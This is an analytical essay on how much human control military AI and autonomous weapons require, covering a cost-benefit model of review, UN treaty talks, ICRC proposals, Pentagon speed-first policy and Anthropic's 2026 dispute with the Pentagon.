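- *D*, the cost of the delay and the reviewer's time.

Without review, the expected loss is *p·L*. With review, the mistakes that the reviewer misses still cost *p*·(1−*q*)·*L*. The force also pays (1−*p*)·*f·B* for good outputs that the reviewer turns down, and it pays *D* every time. Subtracting one total from the other shows that review pays when

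*p·q·L* > (1−*p*)·*f·B* + *D*

The left side is the loss the reviewer prevents, and the right side is the loss from using a reviewer. All five factors that bear on control affect these terms. Severity and reversibility determine *L*. An enemy who feeds the machine false data raises *p*, and errors that are hard to see lower *q*. Short deadlines also lower *q* and usually raise *D*.

All the numbers in the following four cases are invented.

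| Task | *p* | *q* | *L* | *f* | *B* | *D* | Review saves | Review costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering a routine part | 0.02 | 0.5 | $500 | left out | left out | $20 | $5 | At least $20 |
| Clearing an aircraft to fly | 0.02 | 0.5 | $50 million | 0.1 | $10,000 | $1,000 | $500,000 | $1,980 |
| Isolating one office computer | 0.1 | 0.6 | $200 | 0.05 | $20,000 | $500 | $12 | $1,400 |
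| Releasing an offensive cyber tool | 0.05 | 0.4 | $100 million | 0.2 | $1 million | $50,000 | $2 million | $240,000 |

For the routine part, having a clerk review every order would save $5 per order and cost at least $20. Spot checks are enough, and their main purpose is to show whether the software is getting worse. Reviewing every order would save money only if more than 8% of orders were wrong. A clerk who checks 100 orders a month and catches half the mistakes would find about one a month at the present error rate and about four at 8%, a difference she could probably detect over a few months.

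When a program judges whether an aircraft is fit to fly, *p* and *q* are the same as for the part, but a wrong answer could destroy a $50 million aircraft. Review then saves $500,000 and costs $1,980, so a person should check. Review would still be worthwhile if most aircraft with a missed fault landed safely. If only one wrong clearance in a hundred led to a crash, it would save $5,000, more than twice its cost. These figures leave out the risk to the crew's lives, which strengthens the case for review.

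When a security program flags an office computer as infected, it should isolate the machine at once, and a technician should check afterwards. If the alarm is false, somebody loses a few hours of work. Waiting for a reviewer's approval gives an infection time to spread, and the reviewer can make a worse mistake by overruling a correct alarm and leaving an infected computer connected.

An offensive cyber tool may spread from the enemy's network to hospitals or companies, and its operators may be unable to call it back. If the reviewer wrongly refuses to release it, the force loses an opportunity, which I value at $1 million. Review is still worth about eight times its cost.

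On these numbers, reviewing the aircraft saves 100,000 times as much as reviewing the order for parts, though both are sustainment tasks. The order is more like isolating the office computer, and clearing the aircraft is more like releasing the cyber tool. Tasks can therefore differ more within a domain than between domains. A policy that set one level of control for sustainment and another for cyber operations would set the wrong level for some tasks in both.

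The model also shows that the usual name for this view is slightly misleading, because control should rise with the losses a reviewer can prevent minus the losses that waiting causes. Suppose that waiting for a person's approval raises the chance of losing a $2 billion warship to a missile by one percentage point. *D* is then $20 million, and a reviewer who prevents an occasional mistaken shot will rarely save that much. The crew should therefore let the gun fire by itself, even though the stakes are very high.

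### Where the view is weakest

The model has no minimum level of control, so anyone who estimates *D* highly enough can justify no review at all. The official standards allow similar latitude. When the British policy came out, members of the UK Stop Killer Robots campaign welcomed the government's recognition that some weapons would be unacceptable, but found that it lacked detail (Article 36, *New UK Government position on “autonomous weapons”*). Less than three months later, a parliamentary question asked how the ministry would elaborate on the standard to guide officers on which weapons and uses were acceptable (Parallel Parliament, *Autonomous Weapons*, 2022).

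The government's later explanations have not made the minimum much clearer. According to Computer Weekly's *Government insists it is acting responsibly on military AI*, it maintains that people exercise "meaningful human control" through context-appropriate human involvement, but both terms are flexible. In a submission to the UN, the UK Government said it has no fully autonomous weapons, meaning weapons that operate without context-appropriate human involvement or outside human responsibility. A missile that chose its own target within limits set by a commander might not count as fully autonomous under that definition. The promise would be hard to break, because the ministry decides what involvement is appropriate. JSP 936, the British policy that followed, ties the seniority of the approving official to the risk, but that official still has to judge how much control is enough.

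*L* is also hard to estimate in war. Accountants can price an aircraft, but there is no agreed figure for the death of a bystander or for a strike that widens a conflict. *L* can also change while the machine stays the same. If the two sides agree a cease-fire after a target is authorised, attacking it could be disastrous even if the software identifies it perfectly. The United States explains that such an attack may count as "unintended" under its rules.

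A rough estimate of *L* is often good enough. For the aircraft, *L* could be 250 times smaller and review would still save more than it costs. For the cyber tool, *L* could be only about eight times smaller. If the likely loss from spillover were $10 million instead of $100 million, review would save $200,000 and cost $240,000. A planner could easily be wrong by that much when nobody has used the tool before and the planner only partly knows the network. The model also treats errors as separate events. If an enemy alters the stock data so that forty squadrons run short of the same valve, the harm is more than forty times that of a single shortage, since no squadron has a spare to lend.

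Short deadlines also make the reviewer worse at the job. *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, by Boardman and McNeish, uses six dimensions of control from earlier NATO research. They are the person's freedom to choose between courses of action, ability to change what the system does, time to decide, understanding of the situation, understanding of the system, and ability to predict its behaviour. Each is a matter of degree. When a person has too little time, understanding or power but still formally approves each action, the result is "nominal human control", and the person is there mainly to satisfy a policy or to take the blame. Boardman and McNeish are British defence scientists, but their paper does not represent government policy.

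Control is nominal when the reviewer catches almost no wrong releases, so that *q* is close to zero. Under the model, reviewing the cyber tool is no longer worthwhile if the reviewer catches fewer than about one wrong release in twenty. The force should then remove the reviewer, according to the model, even though a wrong release is as dangerous as before. Most people would rather give the reviewer more time or not release the tool.

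The model compares only review with no review, so it leaves out the option of not using a system. With a reviewer who catches 40% of wrong releases, the expected loss is still *p*·(1−*q*)·*L*, or $3 million per release. Whether the operation is worth that risk is a separate decision. The value of *q* used here is invented, and the real value has to come from experiments and accident records.

### Do testing, review and command responsibility supply a minimum?

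Defenders of the view reply that the minimum comes from the procedures around a system. For the United States, these are the testing, operator training and, for new uses of autonomy, senior review that Directive 3000.09 requires. In a later paper, the United States (2019) called internal review and testing "essential" to putting international humanitarian law into practice. In the model's terms, testing can lower *p*, limits on place and time can lower *L*, and training can raise *q*. If the risk is still too high, senior officials can refuse to approve the weapon.

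Past operations give this reply some support. CNA (2018), a US research organisation, found from battlefield experience that human judgement at the moment of pulling the trigger is imperfect, since people misidentify targets too. It recommended combining good targeting practice, policy and testing, and judging the result by how well it prevents mistaken attacks. From studies of Patriot batteries that had shot down friendly aircraft, the United States concluded that operator error often causes such failures, and that better training and adherence to procedures could prevent them. Militaries apply these safeguards mostly before an engagement, so they can help even when the crew has only seconds to decide.

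But procedures mostly guarantee a minimum of effort. The rules require someone to test the system and someone to sign for it, but they set no limit on the risk that may remain afterward. Testing also measures *p* only under the conditions that testers thought of, and an enemy will look for others. British guidance at least calls for control in proportion to the risk, though it gives no figure either.

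NATO was still developing its procedures years after it set out its principles. It set up a Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board to help allies put the principles into practice (NATO 2022). In its revised strategy of July 2024, NATO said it still needed to better understand which testing and certification services were available, so that it could develop a baseline recommendation of best practice.

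Command responsibility is meant to fill the remaining gap. According to the United States, machines are not moral agents, so the people who decide to use force remain accountable however sophisticated the weapon is. Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro (2026), in *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military*, are less confident because of emergent behaviour, the unexpected results that can come from many parts of a system interacting. In battle-management software, it might corrupt the system's goals and lead to inaccurate targeting. The commander would be formally responsible, but it would be hard to say what they did wrong if they had followed every procedure and had no reason to expect the error.

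Responsibility can still help beforehand by giving people a reason to refuse a system they do not understand. The British rule relies on this when it tells responsible officials not to accept a system they cannot adequately control. It will work only if they can refuse without being penalised. The Pentagon's "risk of inaction" records for counter-drone requests discourage refusal.

A standard can vary with context and still have a minimum. For example, it could forbid any weapon whose operators cannot predict roughly what it will attack, whatever the disadvantage of waiting for a better one. A similar issue is in dispute at the UN, where a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) discusses lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), a December draft, adopted the phrase "context-appropriate human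 judgement and control". Earlier that year, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the chair had asked states whether the phrase would allow indirect control, exercised before the weapon selects its target.

In its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026), Human Rights Watch accepted that the exact term for human control mattered less than the substance. It asked for an explicit ban on weapons that inherently lack such control, because the draft listed criteria for control without clearly prohibiting weapons that lacked it. It also wanted to restore an earlier requirement that the weapons' effects be adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to the people responsible for their use.

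The group's final report in September 2026 says that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement. But Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the text omits predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, as well as references to design and development. Human Rights Watch blames certain states, including Russia and the United States, for weakening the text. These omissions are a problem for the view that testing supplies the minimum, because testers look for much the same qualities. The United States has a consistent answer in its 2018 argument that new technology would soon make written standards obsolete, and that states should share good practice and run their own reviews. Each state would then set its own minimum, and other states would have few ways to check it.

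Turkey went further and put on record in a United Nations transcript that the report's references to control and judgement create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control. In November 2026 the parties to the convention gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026), the experts are also to recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding.

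## The view that a person must decide on every use of lethal force

If human control depends only on weighing benefits against harms, a harmful enough delay can always justify leaving the person out. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), UN Secretary-General António Guterres, the Stop Killer Robots campaign and many states want a limit that commanders cannot override: a machine should not decide to kill someone, even when waiting for a person does harm. Their proposals are less absolute. The ICRC's proposal would let a weapon choose a tank as its target, and the crew could die without anyone having approved that particular strike.

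### What the proposals would ban and restrict

Since 2021 the ICRC has asked states to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users cannot adequately predict. For all other autonomous weapons, it has asked states to limit the types of target, the area and duration of use, and use where civilians are present, and to require that people can supervise the weapon and switch it off.

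The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes treaty language for part of this view. One clause would ban any lethal autonomous weapon triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person. The 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines defines such a mine in almost the same words. A second clause would restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military "by nature", such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships. Other objects become lawful targets only through their use, purpose or location, and may stop being targets before the weapon arrives. The ICRC's example is a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then goes back to carrying passengers.

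A drone that loses its radio link and picks a new target itself could therefore attack an armoured vehicle but not a pickup truck that soldiers had borrowed. Even attacking the armoured vehicle would be doubtful under the ICRC's wider position, because no one could switch the drone off.

Stop Killer Robots also wants to ban weapons that target people and to require meaningful human control over the rest. Its *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) counts 130 countries in favour of a legally binding instrument, though they do not all want the same one. According to the campaign, the UN expert group was not discussing a ban on targeting people. The restriction of targets to objects that are military by nature had dropped out of the group's draft by August 2026. Since 2023, Guterres has similarly proposed banning weapons that work without human control and regulating the others. He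 again asked states for "clear prohibitions and restrictions" when the November review conference opened, as Global Issues' *Guterres calls for a legally binding instrument for ‘killer robots'* (2026) reports.

A treaty also has to define what it covers. The expert group's report of September 2026 describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as weapons and technology "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target, causing loss of life, without intervention by an operator. Earlier drafts required the parts to be "functionally integrated". *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), by Aurel Sari in EJIL: Talk!, explains that this would have excluded a weather station that sends data to a missile battery, since the battery can fire without it. Under the looser new wording, lawyers cannot always say in advance which parts make up the weapon in a network where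 any of several sensors may find the target and any of several launchers may hit it. Some sensors and analysis software might need a legal weapons review only because they could feed data to an autonomous weapon.

### The argument from law

The first argument is that machines cannot make the legal judgements an attack requires. The proportionality rule requires a commander to weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage, which have no common unit. Additional Protocol I places this duty on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which means people. Before the conference, the UN human rights office questioned whether machines could make such complex assessments, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026).

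The United States agrees that the law binds people, not weapons, but concludes that a weapon does not have to make the judgement if the commander makes it before launch. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how far in advance a person can judge an attack.

Suppose a commander sends a weapon to destroy any air-defence radar it finds in a valley during the next six hours. She knows a few farmers live there and judges the risk to them acceptable. Four hours later, a column of refugees stops beside a radar. A pilot might see them and turn away, but the weapon detects only the radar and attacks. The commander's judgement was sound when she made it but out of date by the time of the attack. If she had limited the weapon to ten minutes, her judgement would probably have stayed valid for as long as the weapon was active.

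This example supports limits on a mission's duration and area better than it supports a rule that someone must approve each strike. If the mission is short enough and the area small enough, a judgement made at launch is nearly as good as one made at the moment of attack.

The legal argument is stronger for weapons that target people. A soldier stops being a lawful target when he is badly wounded or surrenders, which can happen in seconds. The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which an autonomous weapon could attack people without a significant risk of breaking the law. Even limiting the weapon's operation to ten minutes would not protect a soldier who surrenders in the ninth. In principle, better sensors and software could recognise surrender, so this part of the argument depends on what machines can do.

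### The argument from dignity

The argument from dignity is that a machine wrongs the people it kills even if it makes no mistakes, because nobody considered whether they in particular should die. A soldier who aims at someone can recognise a fellow human being and hold fire, whereas a machine matches sensor data to a profile. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, told the Human Rights Council in 2013 that machines have neither morality nor mortality, and so should not have power over human life and death.

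Critics answer that soldiers already kill people without considering them as individuals, as when an artillery crew fires at a map reference. They add that someone killed by a shell is no better off because a human fired it. The computer scientist Amanda Sharkey, reviewing the debate in 2019, found the appeal to dignity somewhat persuasive but advised opponents of autonomous weapons not to rely on it alone.

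Supporters can reply that someone at least decided to shell that place at that time. But the commander who sends an autonomous weapon into the valley also makes a decision. The two decisions differ most when the weapon roams widely for hours and least when it searches one field for five minutes.

The proposals also apply the principle unevenly, because they restrict weapons that target people more tightly than weapons that target vehicles with people inside. If it wrongs a soldier to be killed because a machine matched him to a profile, it is hard to see why he may be killed because a machine matched his tank. The ICRC's August paper defends the distinction without relying on dignity. It argues for banning weapons that target people because they put the wounded and those surrendering at risk, police forces may adopt them, and they are likely to spread to armed groups and criminals. These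 reasons are more practical than an appeal to dignity and easier to test.

### The argument from responsibility

Human Rights Watch's doubts about holding anyone liable come from an older argument by the philosopher Robert Sparrow. In "Killer Robots" (2007), he considered who could justly be blamed if an autonomous weapon committed what would otherwise be a war crime. He argued that the programmers may have warned that the weapon would sometimes choose badly, the commander did not choose the target and could not predict it, and the machine cannot suffer punishment. Sparrow concluded that using the weapon is wrong if nobody can be responsible for the deaths.

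Criminal law makes the problem worse, since war crimes generally require intent or knowledge. If an officer tries to destroy a radar and a software fault causes the weapon to hit a school, the officer did not intend a crime. He may have been careless, but prosecutors can seldom charge carelessness as a war crime.

Human decisions do not guarantee accountability either. In October 2015, the crew of a US gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. People made every decision in that attack. The US military disciplined 16 of its personnel but brought no criminal charges, because it found that they had not meant to hit a hospital. Still, investigators could question the crew and trace the mistake from person to person. An autonomous weapon's records might be better evidence than a crew's memory, but they may not explain why its software classified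 a hospital as a military building.

States could close part of the gap by making commanders answerable for whatever their weapons do, as the United States says they already are. Such a rule would provide someone to blame, but it would not answer Sparrow's objection that blaming a commander for a choice he could not foresee is unfair. Blaming him is less unfair if he could predict roughly what the weapon would attack, so this argument also depends on predictability.

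### Supply software and cyber operations

This requirement applies to almost nothing in sustainment. Software that orders fuel or forecasts when a pump will fail uses no force against anyone, so the treaty proposals would not cover it. They also would not cover a program that ranks wounded soldiers for evacuation, because it is not a weapon, even though it could cause a death by ranking a soldier too low.

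The ICRC's general approach to AI covers more than its treaty proposal. Its 2019 paper *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Armed Conflict* calls for human control and judgement wherever AI may have serious consequences for people's lives. That would cover the evacuation program. The paper also warns that some tools that search for network weaknesses and attack by themselves might count as "digital autonomous weapons" and raise similar questions about control.

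Another ICRC paper from 2019, *International Humanitarian Law and Cyber Operations during Armed Conflicts*, helps show which cyber operations those would be. The ICRC counts an operation as an attack if it can be expected to cause death, injury or physical damage, directly or indirectly. It gives the example of intensive-care patients who die because a cyber operation against the electricity network cuts off their hospital's power. A person would therefore have to decide on an offensive operation against a power grid, but not on one that only copies files. The ICRC also treats disabling a computer network as an attack, even without physical damage, so the rules on targeting apply even if the operation endangers nobody's life.

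The requirement for a human decision does not apply to cutting an infected office computer off the military's own network. It could apply in spirit to cutting off a server that runs equipment in a field hospital, though treaty drafters have had weapons in mind, not defensive software.

The proposals do not specify when the person must decide. Suppose an AI agent is moving through a power company's network. A commander could approve the whole operation at the start, or approve only the command that opens the circuit breakers. Approval at the start is easy to give, but the commander may not yet know which breakers supply a hospital. The reasoning behind the view favours approving the final command, because a person can only then judge who is likely to be hurt.

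### Missile defences and the case for automated targeting

Opponents point out that ships' defences already fire at incoming missiles without a person approving each shot. This is a good objection to a rule that someone must approve every shot, but not to the ICRC's proposal, which lists missiles among the objects an autonomous weapon may attack. Friendly aircraft are a harder problem, because a missile defence meant to hit only objects can kill a pilot if it mistakes a jet for a missile.

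The other main objection is that automation can save civilians. In March 2018 the United States submitted *Humanitarian Benefits of Emerging Technologies in the Area of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* to the UN talks. The paper lists five benefits. Munitions can destroy or deactivate themselves if they do not strike in time. Software can make commanders more aware of civilians and better predict the effects of a strike. Automated targeting can make attacks more accurate. Machines can also reduce the need to fire immediately in self-defence. A frightened crew may shoot at a car that fails to stop, but an uncrewed vehicle can wait because no crew is at risk.

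Most of these benefits do not require a weapon that chooses its own targets. A treaty could ban weapons that target people and still permit better maps of where civilians are, better forecasts of blast damage and munitions that switch themselves off. The real dispute is over the fourth benefit. Accuracy can mean hitting the selected target or identifying it correctly. Automatic guidance can put a missile within a metre of the vehicle it was tracking, but that does not help if the vehicle is an ambulance. The US paper bases its argument on examples of technology and does not compare how often machines and soldiers misidentify people.

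If machines one day did better than soldiers in such a comparison, a permanent ban would lead to more deaths. The legal argument for it would also weaken, because machines would be breaking the law less often than soldiers. Supporters of a ban would have to rely on dignity, on responsibility or on the danger that the weapons would spread. Some would accept the additional deaths. Others base their support on a forecast about technology, and they might do better to propose a ban that states must review after a fixed period.

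### The UN talks after the November 2026 conference

Most states want negotiations. On 29 October 2026 the First Committee, the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against, according to Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. In December 2024 the United States had supported the Assembly's resolution on the subject, and only Russia, Belarus and North Korea had opposed it. Because an "instrument" may also be voluntary, the campaign's figure of 130 is a better guide than the 163 votes to how many states favour a binding treaty.

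The resolution could not bind the CCW's 128 parties, which decide by consensus. Before their review conference in Geneva, Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru proposed 15 days of negotiations a year in 2027 and 2028, leading to a draft protocol. The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) reports support from around 100 nations and opposition to binding measures from the United States, Russia and Israel.

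*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how supporters gave up the proposal's main terms one by one in the last two days. A "framework protocol" became a "protocol", and then an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning on Saturday 21 November, the text still proposed to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions. By half past three, the parties had dropped both and agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" over two years. Løvold favours a treaty and blames Russia and the United States, but other reports support the main point. Conference president Julien Thöni also said that some countries had objected to "negotiate", according to *Countries open path towards 'killer robots'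 pact* (The New Indian Express, 2026).

Reactions differed mainly over how much that wording matters. UN disarmament chief Izumi Nakamitsu called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible, Anews reports, although Guterres had wanted one concluded by the end of 2026. ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. Three days later, in a statement to the UN Security Council, ICRC president Mirjana Spoljaric said that no weapon should take hostilities "beyond the limits of human control" (ICRC, 2026).

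The pessimists have the better argument about procedure. Any party can block the result in 2028, as any party could in 2026, and the CCW has not produced a new protocol since 2003. The September report also weakened the substance by dropping requirements, such as predictability, that the ICRC had called essential in August.

One way supporters can get around a veto is to use Article 8 of the convention. According to Stop Killer Robots, Article 8 lets any state propose a new protocol in writing, and if at least 65 parties agree, the UN must convene a conference open to all states. The campaign counts 66 parties that accept the expert group's text as a basis for negotiation, but some of them may not want a conference that Russia and the United States oppose.

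States could also write a treaty outside the convention, as they did for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. They could then agree on stricter rules, including the ban on targeting people, but Russia and the United States would probably not join, as they did not join the two earlier treaties. Members can also leave. Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which all border Russia, withdrew from the mine treaty in 2025 and 2026. Members of a treaty on autonomous weapons would face the same pressure to leave if they thought a likely enemy was gaining an advantage from the weapons.

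### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Early in 2026 the AI company Anthropic took a similar position on narrower grounds. It supplied its Claude models to the Pentagon but ruled out their use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted terms that allowed any lawful use. On 26 February, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused to drop the two limits. He wrote that fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defence, but that today's leading AI systems were "simply not reliable enough" to power them. He said Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on research to make the systems more reliable.

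Amodei did not object to military work in general. He listed intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations among the uses already under way, and called the partly autonomous weapons in Ukraine vital to the defence of democracy.

Anthropic's restriction is stricter than the ICRC's proposal in one respect, because it rules out fully autonomous weapons even against tanks. It is looser in another, because it would end once the technology became reliable enough, whereas Heyns's objection would still apply. By allowing operational planning, the company accepted that its software might influence who is killed, as long as a person made the final decision.

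The Pentagon replied that it had no interest in mass surveillance or weapons that operate without human involvement, but that a supplier could not dictate which lawful operations the military carried out. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems.

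The Pentagon's point about authority was reasonable, since few governments would want a contractor to set the limits of their military policy. But its assurance was weaker than it sounded. Directive 3000.09 permits autonomous weapons that pass its reviews, and the Pentagon can rewrite the directive, so "any lawful use" could come to include the weapons it said it did not want. A manufacturer may also know better than its customer where a product fails.

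The first court rulings differed. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin, of the federal district court in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the president's order and the designation. She found that the government had probably punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, which would violate the First Amendment. On 8 April a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a parallel designation under another law while it considered the case. The judges accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some harm, but gave more weight to the military's choice of AI suppliers during an armed conflict. Both rulings concerned the government's treatment of a supplier, and neither court decided whether Claude is reliable enough to control a weapon.

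## The view that speed should set the level of control

A force that waits for a person's decision will sometimes lose because it waited. Many supporters of a treaty accept that risk for weapons that kill, but others think it is too great. They would keep a person in the decision whenever there is time, and let the machine act alone when waiting would mean losing the ship, the battle or the network. Senior officials in Washington and London moved towards this position in 2026, though they also say that people will stay in charge.

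### The case for letting machines act first

The idea that the faster side wins owes much to John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel who described combat as a repeated cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. A side that completes the cycle faster keeps changing the situation before its opponent has reacted to the last change. Suppose an artillery crew can fire and drive away in ninety seconds. Software that can approve a counter-strike in ten seconds has a chance of hitting the guns, but a staff that needs three minutes will hit an empty field, however good its judgement.

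Jamming can make remote approval impossible. Drones in Ukraine can increasingly choose their own targets when Russian jamming cuts off the operator, according to Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026). If a force programs its drones to abort whenever they lose contact, the enemy can defeat them by jamming the signal.

The argument from staffing is weaker. No force can give thousands of drones a pilot each, but approving targets takes far fewer people than flying. Suppose 1,000 drones each find one possible target an hour, and an officer needs two minutes to check it. The checks would take 2,000 minutes an hour, which is enough work for 34 officers. Those officers would fall behind if targets came in bursts, since checking 200 in five minutes would take 80 officers. A shortage of staff is therefore a good reason to automate flying and searching, but it justifies automating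 the decision to attack only at the busiest moments.

On this view, people exercise most of their control before launch, through the commander's orders, preset limits and testing. The same reasoning applies to defending networks against fast intrusions. The quality of the limits and tests is therefore crucial, because nobody may be able to correct a mistake in them once the machine is running.

### Speed as Pentagon policy

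Pete Hegseth made speed a general policy on 9 January 2026, when he ordered the Pentagon to become an "AI-first" force. In a strategy memo signed that day, the Department of War (2026) describes military AI as a race in which "speed wins" and tells officials to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". In AI research, alignment means how well a system's behaviour matches what people intend.

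The memo turns this into orders. Suppliers' newest models should reach the forces within 30 days of public release. A "Barrier Removal Board" meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by statute. Hegseth wants officials to remove obstacles in areas such as testing and certification, and to weigh risks as if the country were at war. Agent Network, one of seven priority projects, develops AI agents for battle management, including the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to attacking it.

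Most of these orders concern how fast the Pentagon buys and updates AI, not how fast a weapon decides. Boyd's argument supports updating a drone quickly when the enemy changes jammers every few weeks. It gives little reason to rush a program that forecasts pump failures, yet the memo requires speed "across all components".

Hurried adoption can also weaken the controls that the speed view relies on. If control moves from the operator to the tester, less testing means less control. Directive 3000.09 is department policy, not a statute, so the board's power might extend to parts of it, although under the directive only the deputy secretary can waive senior review. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) finds a similar problem in NSPM-11, the presidential memorandum of June 2026, which is based on the assumption that the Pentagon can pursue speed and safety at the same time. That can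 work for software whose early mistakes do little harm, but a weapon used near civilians can do serious harm before anyone learns from its mistakes.

#### Counting delay as a risk

Hegseth's counter-drone memo of 28 September 2026 has a stronger justification, because a base without working defences remains exposed while it waits for approval. ExecutiveGov reports that commanders must weigh the risk of delay as well as the risk of using the equipment. An official who rejects a request must sign an explanation. If an approving office doesn't answer within 30 days, the requester must tell Hegseth's front office. Approvers are to issue interim or conditional approvals when tests indicate low or manageable risk.

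It is reasonable to count the harm done by delay, as any sensible comparison of review with no review does. The danger is in counting it more carefully than the harm done by mistakes. Vincent reports that in the November version of the memo, Hegseth wrote that "self-imposed restrictions" would not delay protection against drones. Some of those restrictions exist to stop a base from shooting down a friendly aircraft. The department said, however, that the September memo left the rules on operational use unchanged. That memo speeds up permission to have and use a system, but does not authorise the system to fire without a person.

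#### Project Agincourt

Two days after signing the counter-drone memo, Hegseth announced Project Agincourt, a one-year effort to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters, the Autonomous Warfare Command. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that under a memo of 30 November, the Pentagon is to send President Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027, and the command is to reach initial operational capability by 1 October 2027. Each service will also set up a component command, according to Myers and Tucker (2026), in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*.

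The command is still a proposal. National Law Review explains that the president can create it under existing law, but the Senate must confirm its commander, and the budget and purchasing powers that Hegseth wants may need legislation. The project's leaders wrote that if Congress does not act, Hegseth can delegate the powers he already has.

The command's approved mission is to build cheap unmanned forces in large numbers and to win "the cost exchange", which means making the enemy spend more than the United States does. The mission does not mention the human role, which Directive 3000.09 still governs. But commanders of a force with far more machines than people would be under constant pressure to let the machines act alone. The services are also to create new career fields for robotics, which would ease the shortage of operators.

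A Senate bill would authorise a similar command with its own authority for operational testing. The organisation responsible for fielding drones quickly would also judge whether they were ready. The bill partly offsets this by giving the Pentagon's separate test office a role in checking autonomous weapons.

The Army's plans put systems with very different risks on the same timetable. Its guidance of 1 October calls for faster fielding of both autonomous "fires" and resupply boats by fiscal year 2028. A weapon that goes astray may kill someone, which is a graver risk than a stray boat losing its cargo. If the harm from waiting is to set the level of control, that harm needs to be assessed separately for each system.

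### The revised targeting doctrine

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new edition of its doctrine on joint targeting, the procedures by which US forces decide what to attack. Bloomberg News reviewed the unpublished text, and NDTV carried Bloomberg's report. A new chapter on the future says that in current practice "a human initiates actions". It foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would move the person from in the loop to on the loop. It adds that the speed of future warfare and rivals' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

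The doctrine also warns that forces must avoid relying too much on AI output without human oversight, and that automation "is not a replacement for human thinking". It says autonomy raises moral and legal dilemmas that call for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but it doesn't provide them.

When Bloomberg asked about the changes, a Pentagon official replied that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. At the same time, the Pentagon announced a network of AI agents for battle management and targeting. The Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said the network would keep human judgement at the centre of every targeting decision.

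The statement and the doctrine are compatible if the statement describes the present and the doctrine describes a possible future. The statement also covers only "critical" decisions, so an AI system could send a drone back for a second look at a vehicle while a person still approved any strike. But few operational decisions are more critical than a decision to attack. If AI ever initiates attacks while people only monitor them, the Pentagon will have to abandon the statement or narrow the meaning of "critical".

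Phalanx guns on US warships can find and fire at incoming missiles automatically, so the statement is true today only if the Pentagon does not count such older systems as AI. The word "always" also makes the statement stricter than Directive 3000.09, which allows autonomous weapons after review. The directive is a better guide to what US forces may do than the statement, which was a comment to a reporter.

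### Britain, Ukraine, Russia and China

In May 2026, Britain's armed forces minister, Al Carns, gave the clearest political statement of the speed view. He told the Financial Times that it must be possible to remove the person from the process when necessary, because Britain's adversaries will not work under the same constraints. Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Βρετανία* (2026), a Greek account of the interview, adds that he had exceptional cases in mind and saw no conflict with government policy.

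Limits that people set in advance can satisfy Britain's 2022 policy, so Semafor overstates the existing rule when it describes British officials as considering whether to lift a requirement that humans always choose targets. For the same reason, Carns was largely right that his position fits the policy. His remarks are harder to reconcile with Britain's assurance to a UN body, reported in Info7's *Evalúa Reino Unido usar armas sin intervención humana*, that it has no plans for autonomous weapons outside human supervision. With the person taken out of the process, supervision would mean only that someone had set the limits.

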